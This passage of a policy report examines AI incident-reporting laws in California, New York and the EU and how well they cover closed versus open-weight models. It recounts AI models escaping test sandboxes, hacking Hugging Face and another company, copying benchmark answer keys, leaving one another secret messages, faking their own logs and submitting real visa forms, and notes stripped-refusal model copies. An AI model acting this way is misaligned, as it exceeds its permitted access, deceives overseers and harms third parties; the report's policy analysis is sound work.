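The laws in the table also have no separate category for an event that happens mainly to open-weight models, in which someone downloads a model, strips out its refusals and uploads the result under a new name. The closest equivalent for a closed model is a version that a customer has fine-tuned on the provider's servers, but the provider knows which customer made it and can withdraw it. The laws list the theft of weights because it puts a powerful model in the hands of people whom the developer cannot supervise, and republishing a model without its safeguards raises a similar danger.

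### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that models from at least four developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, had got out of their test environments. The OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot cases allow a comparison because the developers released their models in different ways. OpenAI's case was the most serious. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July and added to it over the following week. The company was measuring its models' hacking skills on a benchmark, ExploitGym, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The test environment had no direct internet connection and could only fetch software packages through an internal proxy server.

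The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, broke into its servers with stolen credentials and more such flaws, and took the solutions from its production database. They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other online services.

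One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product. Another was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the breach mainly to the company's internal research model. Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack first.

California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report of the breach. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out three of the four categories. Lawmakers had weakened a provision on hacking so that companies need to report it only when it causes physical harm, the San Francisco Public Press reported when SB 53 became law.

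That leaves the category for deception, which Arnold and Llerena analysed in July. They thought the evaluation exception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest condition to meet was that the breach had to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

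The evidence of deception has since become stronger. According to Mission Local, OpenAI allowed two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the breach. In late August, after Snow had testified, they reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Their report does not settle whether the breach met the condition on catastrophic risk, however, so California might well reach the same answer today. Arnold and Llerena object to the design of the rule itself. Officials often can't tell whether an event shows deception or higher risk until they have the details, but SB 53 requires a company to provide details only if the event has already met those conditions.

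### Why OpenAI notified the EU

EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the breach. Officials later said OpenAI had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI was required to notify the Commission.

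One dispute is over whether incidents during testing count. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems (MLex, 2026). The policy analyst Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. A Commission official has said that the Act can apply if an escape affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

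Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report depends partly on which models had been released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, argues that OpenAI had reporting duties because GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. But Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the model chiefly responsible was never put on the market. The case for a legal duty therefore rests mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says played the smaller part.

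The other dispute is about severity. The EU's rules suit the event better than California's. Breaking into another company's production servers is a cyberattack, for which the Code sets a five-day reporting deadline, whereas SB 53 has no category for a cyberattack that injures nobody. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the compliance trainer Hennis (2026) recalls that OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. He adds that signatories recognise that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and that the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover. A cautious company might therefore report even if it doubted that it had to, so the notification is weak evidence of what the Act requires.

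OpenAI's later reports do not make the threshold clearer. Outside researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed receiving no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Press accounts conflict over another case, in which agents turned a German-language wiki into their own message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it, while Hennis and The Next Web wrote that the Commission had confirmed a filing. Hennis doubts that the wiki case met the Act's definition, because it killed nobody, disrupted no infrastructure and did little property damage.

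A developer that planned to publish its weights would have had the same control over the test and the same logs as OpenAI. SB 53 would not have required either developer to report such a breach, and in the EU both could have argued that the testing exemption applied. The definitions treat the two equally here only because they exclude most of what can go wrong.

This gap leaves out a large share of the use of the strongest models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A rule that applies only after release never covers a model that the company doesn't release, such as OpenAI's prototype.

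### Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model, available to customers through an API since 9 July. Irregular, an outside testing company, failed to block the model's internet access during a hacking exercise. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026). The same day, technology journalist Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported changes to the victim's internal systems. Accounts differ on whether Meta named the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that it did not.

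Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover this case either. There was no general federal law to apply instead. Two days after the disclosure, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask whether the company had told any federal agency and to request a time-stamped account of when it detected the activity and when it warned the victim. In the EU, a duty to report would depend on whether Muse Spark 1.1 was on the European market when Irregular tested it, and on whether the changes amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property.

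Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the open-weight case. Frontier Security, a US start-up, was testing the model's defensive security skills inside sandbox software that the UK's AISI had written. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, copied the benchmark's answer key from GitHub and read the solution from disk. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* stresses that it did not hack anyone. According to RANE (2026), Frontier Security published the finding on 5 August, by which time Moonshot had been due to release the weights.

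No category in California's definition covers Kimi K3's escape from a UK cybersecurity sandbox. The model caused no injury, and the controls it got around belonged to Frontier Security, not to the model's developer. The escape caused none of the EU's four serious outcomes either. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) classifies the event as a hazard because it could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

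The OECD's monitor uses AI to write its entries, and its labels need careful reading. The Kimi K3 entry places the test in the UK, apparently because the sandbox software came from there. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred but still labels the Meta case an incident because it counts an attack as a harm in itself. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same label to the breach at Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database, whose definition includes near misses, lists the Meta case as incident 1649 on its page *Muse Spark 1.1*.

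| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release type | A released closed model and an internal prototype | Closed | Open-weight |
| First to disclose | Hugging Face, the victim | Meta and the press, on the same day | Frontier Security, the tester |
| Effect outside the test | Break-in and theft of benchmark solutions | Break-in and changes to internal systems | Internet access, but no break-in |
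| Report required in California? | No, according to state officials | No, according to Mission Local | No category fits |
| Report required in the EU? | Disputed; OpenAI notified the Commission | Unclear | Apparently not |
| OECD label | Incident | Incident | Hazard |

In these cases, the OECD's labels correspond to the harm done, not the release type. This is only weak evidence of neutrality, because the only open-weight model also did the least damage. The cases differ more clearly in who knew about the event. Meta had arranged its test with Irregular, so a law could have required Meta to report the result. Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 independently, and a law that binds only developers would have required a report from Moonshot, which did not run the test.

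### Adding near misses and internal incidents

The definitions would cover many more of these events if mandatory schemes included near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recommended both changes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It also proposed independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of safe harbours (see "Whether even-handedness wins developers' trust and participation").

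Arnold and Llerena argue for a similar change. They would require reports of any event likely to change what governments know about the risks, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safety measures. To limit the burden, they suggest brief reports for this broad class of events and fuller ones only for a narrow class. Most companies could periodically report anonymised, combined figures instead of filing an urgent report after each event.

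Covering internal incidents would make the definitions more useful without favouring either kind of model. OpenAI would clearly have had to report the breach at Hugging Face, and Meta the Muse Spark 1.1 case. Meta would have had the same duty if the test had involved Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it planned to publish. This equality ends once the weights are released, because another company can then download the model and train it further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. New faults can arise during that training, and the original developer cannot report them, so the law would have to treat the modifier as a developer too (see "Which developers must report, and what it costs them").

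Near misses are more difficult. A harmful event leaves a victim who may complain to somebody, but a near miss may leave nothing except a line in a log, and the log belongs to whoever ran the model. Take again the invented model that deletes records, whose developer learned of 80 harmful events on its own service and five involving downloaded copies. Suppose that each version also causes 1,000 near misses a month. The developer finds 600 of them in its own logs but hears of only five involving the copies, because few people write to a developer about something that almost went wrong. Widening the definition would then have this effect:

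| The law covers | Reports from the hosted service | Reports from downloaded copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events only | 80 | 5 | 16 to 1 |
| Harmful events and near misses | 680 | 10 | 68 to 1 |

The scheme collects more information about both versions, but the information is less balanced between them. Anyone who compared the totals would conclude that the hosted version was 68 times as dangerous, even though the two behaved identically. A closed provider could fairly complain about that comparison. Developers of open-weight models would worry instead that regulators might take their few reports as a sign that they were hiding something.

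This is a reason to be careful with the counts, but not to exclude near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses as part of routine detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. That might suit a closed provider with full logs and a few trusted competitors, but it has no obvious place for a tester like Frontier Security, whose finding reached the public through its own post and the press.

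The EU's Code partly covers near misses. According to Hennis, signatories must take them into account when they identify systemic risks, reassess their safety framework and update a model's documentation. Act legal adds that a final incident report must include patterns that appear connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Providers therefore track near misses continuously but report them only after something more serious has happened. This spares the AI Office many minor reports, but it may not learn about a series of near misses until harm occurs.

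Changing a few words would do more to even out the definitions than adding near misses alone. California's deception category could cover a model that deceives whoever is operating it, not only its developer. The EU's five-day category, which covers the theft of weights, could also include publishing a frontier model with its safeguards removed. A law would have to limit that addition to the most capable models, because people upload altered copies of smaller ones all the time. Under the California change, the hospital whose copy of Kimi K3 disabled its logging would have had a reportable incident, though Moonshot would learn of it only if the hospital got in touch.

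## Who can detect and report an incident

A scheme learns of an incident only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an incident and reports it. The provider of a closed model is well placed to do this because every request passes through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can monitor its own hosted service in the same way, but sees almost nothing of the copies that other people run.

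### How a closed provider learns of an incident

For closed models, detection starts with the account that customers register before use. The provider can check who they are, a practice banks call "know your customer". Casper and colleagues list these checks, along with monitoring for misuse and enforcing usage rules, among the controls that API access allows. Account records also let a provider connect a suspicious request with the same customer's other activity.

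Sidhu and colleagues describe how the provider then screens the traffic in layers. Filters and classifiers (programs trained to recognise harmful content) check inputs and outputs while the user waits, so they have to be fast. Slower, more thorough classifiers analyse whatever is flagged. Other monitors periodically review accumulated logs to find failures that the fast checks can't recognise. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms and grade each incident's severity.

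The layers detect different kinds of incident. In the earlier invented example, a model sometimes deletes records when a user asks it to tidy files. A filter for harmful content would flag neither the request nor the model's reply that it had finished. A log review might reveal an unusual number of delete commands, if somebody thought to look for them. More probably, a customer would complain, and the provider would then search its logs for the same fault in other accounts. Filters are better suited to deliberate misuse, where the request itself often looks suspicious.

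According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear way to report to them. A developer can do all of this just as easily for an open-weight model as for a closed one.

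### What a closed provider misses

Automated monitoring misses many incidents even on a provider's own servers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, rather than monitors, had reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Production incidents are faults in a running service, such as outages, which software is fairly good at noticing. Bad medical advice produces no error message, so providers may depend even more on people to report harms of that kind, though the study didn't measure this.

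Providers also cannot see into their customers' systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with officials and outside experts. According to research it quotes, "developers, hosts and providers have only partial information" about a system in use. If a bank builds a loan assistant on a closed model, the provider sees the text going in and out but not which applicants the bank turned down.

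A provider may know about an incident but be unable to give a scheme the details. Its activity logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, and Rao and colleagues add that promises to business customers may also block sharing. When employees use AI services through personal accounts, their employer cannot see the activity, and work for a hospital looks like private use in the provider's records.

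A closed provider can also be slow to disclose its own model's actions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic disclosed the applications in October, at least four months after the first ones, though it may have spent some of that time investigating. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but a company can't disclose an incident before noticing it.

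Hugging Face detected and contained the agent that breached it before OpenAI traced the agent to its own models, according to OpenAI's statement in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Both cases happened during tests, with no customers to report problems, so they are weak evidence of how well providers monitor their commercial services.

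Logs may be unreliable, as in the Hugging Face breach, where the records were partly faked. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as a barrier to security monitoring, because a system may act differently when it recognises that it is being monitored. Even a provider with complete logs would need an independent record to check them against, such as the network traffic or the victim's own files.

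### When somebody else runs the weights

A host or private owner of an open-weight model can run the same layers of monitoring as a closed provider, but the developer doesn't receive the results, and nobody else has to collect them.

| Source of information | Closed model | Open-weight model on a host's servers | Open-weight model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account records | Provider | Host | None, unless the download required contact details |
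| Filters on inputs and outputs | Provider | Host, if it uses them | Owner, if they install them |
| Logs | Provider | Host and deployer | Owner, if they keep them |
| User complaints | Provider or deployer | Host or deployer | Owner, who may be the only user |
| News, research and public databases | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |

Several hosts often serve the same weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) gives Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as examples. Many users also run the weights on their own hardware. Each host sees only its own customers' incidents, so they may all miss a pattern, as in the earlier example of the 500 employers.

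Governor Hochul's memo on signing New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If third parties have modified the model, the memo lets the developer describe the limits of its knowledge in the report, as the law firm Burgher Gray explains in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The AI Alliance, which campaigned for changes on behalf of open-source developers, had opposed a broader duty in an earlier draft, calling downstream monitoring with 72-hour reports "infeasible in the open source context".

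The memo's terms are reasonable for developers, who can't report events they have no way of knowing about. But if a developer never learns of an event, the 72 hours never start, and the law doesn't require the host or business that does know to report it.

### What remains visible for open-weight models

Developers, researchers and regulators still have some evidence about downloaded copies. It comes from hosts' records, public copies, marks in the models or their outputs, and comparisons with hosted versions.

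Hosting platforms' records are the easiest to get. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines how a regulator might track open-weight models that people use to make non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It explains that these platforms record download counts, the base model that an uploader says a new version came from, and example images that users post. Developers can also require contact details before a download, which creates a list of who obtained the file.

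These records are fairly good evidence of a model's popularity but poor evidence of how people use it. Mai and colleagues warn that many of the signals are self-reported and easy to falsify, and that they disappear once a model moves to a file-sharing site or private forum. A download may serve a company with a million customers or sit unused on a laptop. A contact list covers only people who downloaded the file from the official page.

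Altered copies on public sites are better evidence of danger. Mai and colleagues cite researchers who identified 35,000 publicly hosted variants that could generate non-consensual images of individuals. Many such variants are small add-on files that adjust a base model, and a person can train one on a home computer with a few pictures. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Searching public sites can show that a dangerous copy exists, which Wei and Heim would class as a hazard, but not that it harmed anyone. Such a search also misses unpublished copies.

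Watermarks could connect an output to a model. A watermark is a hidden signal, such as a slight statistical pattern in the choice of words or pixels. Some methods use code that adds the signal while the model generates output, so they don't work if a user switches that code off. Others train the signal into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can still make watermarks undetectable. These modifications include quantization (storing weights less precisely to save space), fine-tuning, merging several models and pruning (deleting some of the weights).

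Mai and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning removes image watermarks. A watermark that survives can help the police identify which model made an image found on a seized device. It is less useful to the developer, who can search for marked images in public but can't find those that people keep private. An investigator can learn almost nothing from the absence of a watermark.

Researchers can also infer how models are related by comparing their weights. Casper and colleagues call this heritage inference and describe methods that have reconstructed models' family trees from weights alone. Testing whether two models are related takes little compute, but mapping a whole platform takes much more because n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing 2,000 models takes about 2 million tests. The methods are also less reliable for merged models, models trained on another's outputs,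 and models whose origins someone has deliberately hidden.

Heritage tests are therefore most useful after a report has arrived. If a hospital's assistant disables its own logging and the hospital hands over the weights, an investigator can compare them with those of a few likely parent models. Few developers seem to have prepared for this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of widely used open-weight models, including the most-downloaded 2025 release from each of ten organisations, and found no mention of any provenance method, though they caution that a developer may use one without mentioning it.

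Finally, a developer that hosts its own model can use what it sees there to infer what is happening to downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues suggest learning from the abuse of comparable closed APIs, and a hosted version of the same model is a closer match. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release partly for this reason. Moonshot, for example, had twelve days of API use to learn from before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

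Suppose the hosted version of the record-deleting model wrongly deletes records in two of every 10,000 tidying tasks. If downloaded copies do a million such tasks a month, the developer would expect about 200 deletions, and if they do 5 million, about 1,000. This estimate is reasonable for a fault that both versions share. It is much less reliable for misuse, because people who want a model without safeguards have good reason to avoid the developer's API, and it misses any fault that a modifier introduces. The estimate can warn people about a problem, but it gives a scheme no victim, date or log to investigate.

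### Why the number of reports can mislead

A simple model shows how far these differences can distort a scheme's figures:

reported incidents = events × chance of detection × chance of reporting

In this invented example, a closed model and an open-weight model each cause 100 events in a year, and whoever detects an event reports it with a probability of 0.8. The closed model's provider detects 60% of its model's events, and the open-weight model's developer detects 10%.

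| | Events | Chance of detection | Chance of reporting | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, provider only | 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48 |
| Open-weight model, developer only | 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Open-weight model, developer and hosts | 100 | 0.37 | 0.8 | About 30 |
| Closed model, provider and a similar second channel | 100 | 0.72 | 0.8 | About 58 |

The third row adds reports from hosts, which detect 30% of events independently of the developer. The probability that both miss an event is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so together they detect 37% of events, and reports rise from 8 to about 30.

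Independent detection by hosts and the developer is a strong assumption. The total would be 24 if hosts saw every event that the developer saw, and 32 if they never saw the same one. Adding the same second channel raises the closed total by about 10 reports and the open-weight total by about 22, because the closed model's provider has already found most of the events.

Nobody can rank the two models' safety from the raw counts. In the first two rows, the closed model has six times as many reports as the open-weight one, although both caused the same number of events. The open-weight model would have to cause 600 events for its developer's reports to match the closed model's 48. Dividing each count by the chance of detection would correct the comparison, but only if that chance were known. If the open-weight developer's chance of detection could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, its 8 reports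 would be consistent with 50 to 200 events.

A fair comparison must also account for how much people use each model. Suppose the closed model's 100 events happened over 10 million tasks, a rate of 10 per million. If the open-weight model did between 2 million and 50 million tasks, its 100 events would put its rate between 2 and 50 per million. That is anywhere from a fifth of the closed model's rate to five times it. Download counts aren't enough to work out the rate because they count files, not tasks.

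Closed providers know their own usage but rarely publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that the use and impact of their main models after release were among the subjects companies were most opaque about. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Outsiders therefore lack the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates for either kind of model. A scheme could ask closed providers and hosts for these figures but could only guess at use on private machines, which matters for any statistics it publishes (see "How an even-handed scheme would be run").

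### Reporting along the supply chain

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should span the whole deployment supply chain to improve detection for open-weight models, because open weights make it hard for developers to observe incidents. Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab published the October memo, which responds to New York's RAISE Act.

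They are also concerned about smaller models. They point to a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that copies itself from device to device, and that this worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Such a worm makes no calls to a developer's API, so its victims and the security firms that help them would be best placed to report it.

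Matias and Zhang also note that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Laws that identify risky models by the computing power used to train them do not account for such agents, so Matias and Zhang would use criteria such as autonomy, tool use and where a model operates.

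Their other recommendations aim to make people who see an incident more likely to report it. They say the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They want infrastructure that makes reporting easier, as well as strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues also complained about the lack of incentives to report.

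In the invented example, if hosts reported only 40% of the incidents they detected instead of 80%, the total for the open-weight model would be about 19 instead of 30. Conflicts of interest could affect this rate unevenly, because some hosts also sell their own models and might report a rival's failures more readily.

Matias and Zhang also warn that AI models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to minimise the problem. This strengthens the case for collecting accounts from several sources, because if an agent hides an action from the company that runs it, the owner of the system it damaged may still have a record.

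Aviation provides the best evidence that several sources help. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, most of which involve birds. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the FAA's air traffic branch supplied 7% of all reports in the database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

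If nobody else would have reported the collisions in that first 7%, coverage without the air traffic staff would have been about 85%. The gain of six percentage points is modest because the main channel was already good. Open-weight models lack a strong main channel, so a second one might add more, as in the invented example. But for the same reason, AI reporting is unlikely to approach 91%. A bird strike often leaves a mark on an aircraft that an identifiable airline owns and inspects. An altered model on a rented server may have no known owner, and the person it harms may not realise that AI was involved.

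Pesticides are a closer comparison for open-weight models. A manufacturer sells a chemical that other people distribute, mix and spray, and it may never hear from a farm worker who falls ill. Wei and Heim describe a large reporting network that includes agricultural workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most US state governments, several federal agencies and international bodies. A country can therefore collect reports from many parties about a product that spreads far beyond its maker. Wei and Heim don't estimate how many poisonings the network captures, so this example doesn't show how well such a system works.

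A worker made sick by pesticides is also likely to see a doctor, who may recognise the symptoms and know where to report them. A shopkeeper whose downloaded assistant has corrupted the accounts has nobody in that role. The shopkeeper might call an IT contractor, who would restore a backup and report nothing. In hospitals, patients can help detect incidents too. In an emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers identified some.

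Wei and Heim suggest several ways to organise reports from many parties. A country could run separate systems for different parts of the supply chain, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Or it could run one main system with different forms for different people, as the US does for medicines with MedWatch. For open-weight models, one system with several forms has the advantage of letting its operator compare a host's account with a customer's. The section "Which developers must report, and what it costs them" discusses whether a company that modifies a model should legally count as its developer.

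### Objections to reporting by more parties

Wider reporting produces duplicates. If Composer 2 deleted a customer's database, the customer, Cursor, Fireworks and a journalist might each report it, and a careless scheme operator would record four incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list a related question as unsettled: whether a failure that happens again counts as one incident or many. To merge duplicates correctly, the operator needs details such as the time, the exact model version and the account affected. But Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and activity details in incident reports could help a third party identify users, so the operator must protect the details it collects.

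Duplicate reports can also help estimate the total number of incidents, including unreported ones. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. An operator can do the same with two independent reporting channels. If one channel reports n₁ incidents, the other reports n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. In the invented example, the developer reports 8 incidents and the hosts report 24, with about 2 in common, which gives an estimate of 96, close to the true total of 100.

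The method is fragile with numbers this small. With one incident in common instead of two, the estimate would be 192, and with three it would be 64. The estimate will also be too low if both channels tend to notice the same dramatic events, because that inflates the overlap. Still, an operator that deleted duplicates without counting them would lose one of its few clues to how many incidents it is missing.

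Another worry is that people without training will send in poor reports. New York's reporting mechanism will be open to the public as well as developers, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an article from the insurance and risk publisher IRMI. A report must include the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Few people outside the field could explain whether a model's deception had materially raised catastrophic risk. Even experts at the workshops held by Rao and colleagues were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

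Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that people may not report incidents if the process is too burdensome or they don't know it exists. A simpler form would bring in more reports, but they would contain less of what investigators need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that help explain why an agent failed: its activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. Existing public databases usually lack sensitive material, such as the agent's written reasoning, because contributions are voluntary.

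Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers retain this material and give it to investigators on request. The person who notices an incident would then not have to explain it. The shopkeeper could report that an assistant had corrupted the accounts, and the scheme's operator could ask the company that supplied the assistant for its logs. This works for an open-weight model when a business runs it. If the shopkeeper downloaded the model and kept no logs, the short report may be the only evidence.

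*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, argues for collecting reports on frontier AI from use in the field, through a system modelled on those in healthcare and transport, because many risks depend on context and may become apparent only after release. Imperfect reports from the public are therefore useful as a first sign of trouble, even when they lack the detail to show what caused it.

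The most serious objection concerns the privacy of hosts' customers. A host, which rents out computing power to run models, could detect many more incidents by reading its customers' requests, but those customers have not agreed to be monitored, and some chose open weights for privacy. Tse and colleagues list keeping sensitive data on particular premises and working without an internet connection among the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital that left a closed provider to keep its patients' records private would gain little if its host had to inspect them.

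US law on child sexual abuse material imposes a narrower duty. Mai and colleagues explain that platforms must report such material to a national clearinghouse once they become aware of it. A similar rule for AI incidents could require a host to report what it learns from complaints, security alerts or its normal checks, without having to search all traffic. However, while a host can often recognise an abusive image from the image alone, it may see nothing wrong during an AI incident. The host of the record-deleting model would see a request to tidy files and a list of commands, and the damage would occur on the customer's computer.

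Heavier monitoring could also push people away from hosts. In the invented example, suppose that 75 of the open-weight model's 100 events happen on hosts' servers and hosts notice 40% of them, which gives the earlier figure of 30 detected events. If a monitoring duty led to a third of the 75 events moving to private machines, hosts would notice only 20, and reports from the developer and hosts together would fall from about 30 to 22. People planning a crime would be the most likely to move, so reports of deliberate misuse would fall the most. A duty to report only the incidents a host knows about would drive fewer people away, but it would also give hosts a reason not to look closely.

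## What can be done once an incident is reported

Tse and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model can usually do more about a reported incident than the developer of an open-weight model, whose corrections help only the people who choose to install them.

| Response | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The provider changes the service for everyone | The developer publishes a corrected version, and each host or owner decides whether to install it |
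| Roll back | The provider restores an earlier version | Each owner can reinstall an earlier file, which the developer can only recommend |
| Suspend accounts | The provider blocks abusive customers | Hosts can block their own customers, but nobody can block a private owner |
| Withdraw | The provider stops serving the model | The developer and hosts delete their copies, but downloaded copies remain |
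| Warn users | The provider writes to registered customers | The developer posts a notice and writes to anyone who left contact details |

Patching a model is less exact than patching ordinary software. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' policies on reported flaws, lists as an open question whether models can be "patched" at all. A provider can quickly change the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or add a filter, but the fault stays in the weights until someone retrains them. A developer can also publish a filter with open weights. Casper and colleagues note that users can easily switch it off, though a host that wants a safe service has no reason to.

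The effect of a host removing a model depends partly on the model's size. Most people use a model as large as Kimi K3 through a host, so they would lose access if the main hosts dropped it. But the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of when to publish weights. Many companies could keep running it on their own machines.

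### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update shows how quickly a closed provider can act. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

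OpenAI also changed how it prepares later releases. It had launched the update after good results in automated tests and a small user trial, even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of its pre-launch tests measured flattery, so it began adding one. It also identified a probable cause, a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. A developer of open-weight models could have learned all of this from a good incident report, since only the rollback required control of the running model.

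OpenAI has no such control over gpt-oss-120b, which it published later in 2025. Before releasing it, OpenAI therefore tested a deliberately corrupted version.

Suppose gpt-oss-120b had been published with GPT-4o's fault. At the 3 million downloads a month that Casper and colleagues report, people would have downloaded it about 400,000 times in the four days OpenAI took to start rolling back GPT-4o. Downloads are only a rough guide to the number of copies in use. OpenAI could have posted a corrected version just as quickly, but it would not have known how many people switched to it.

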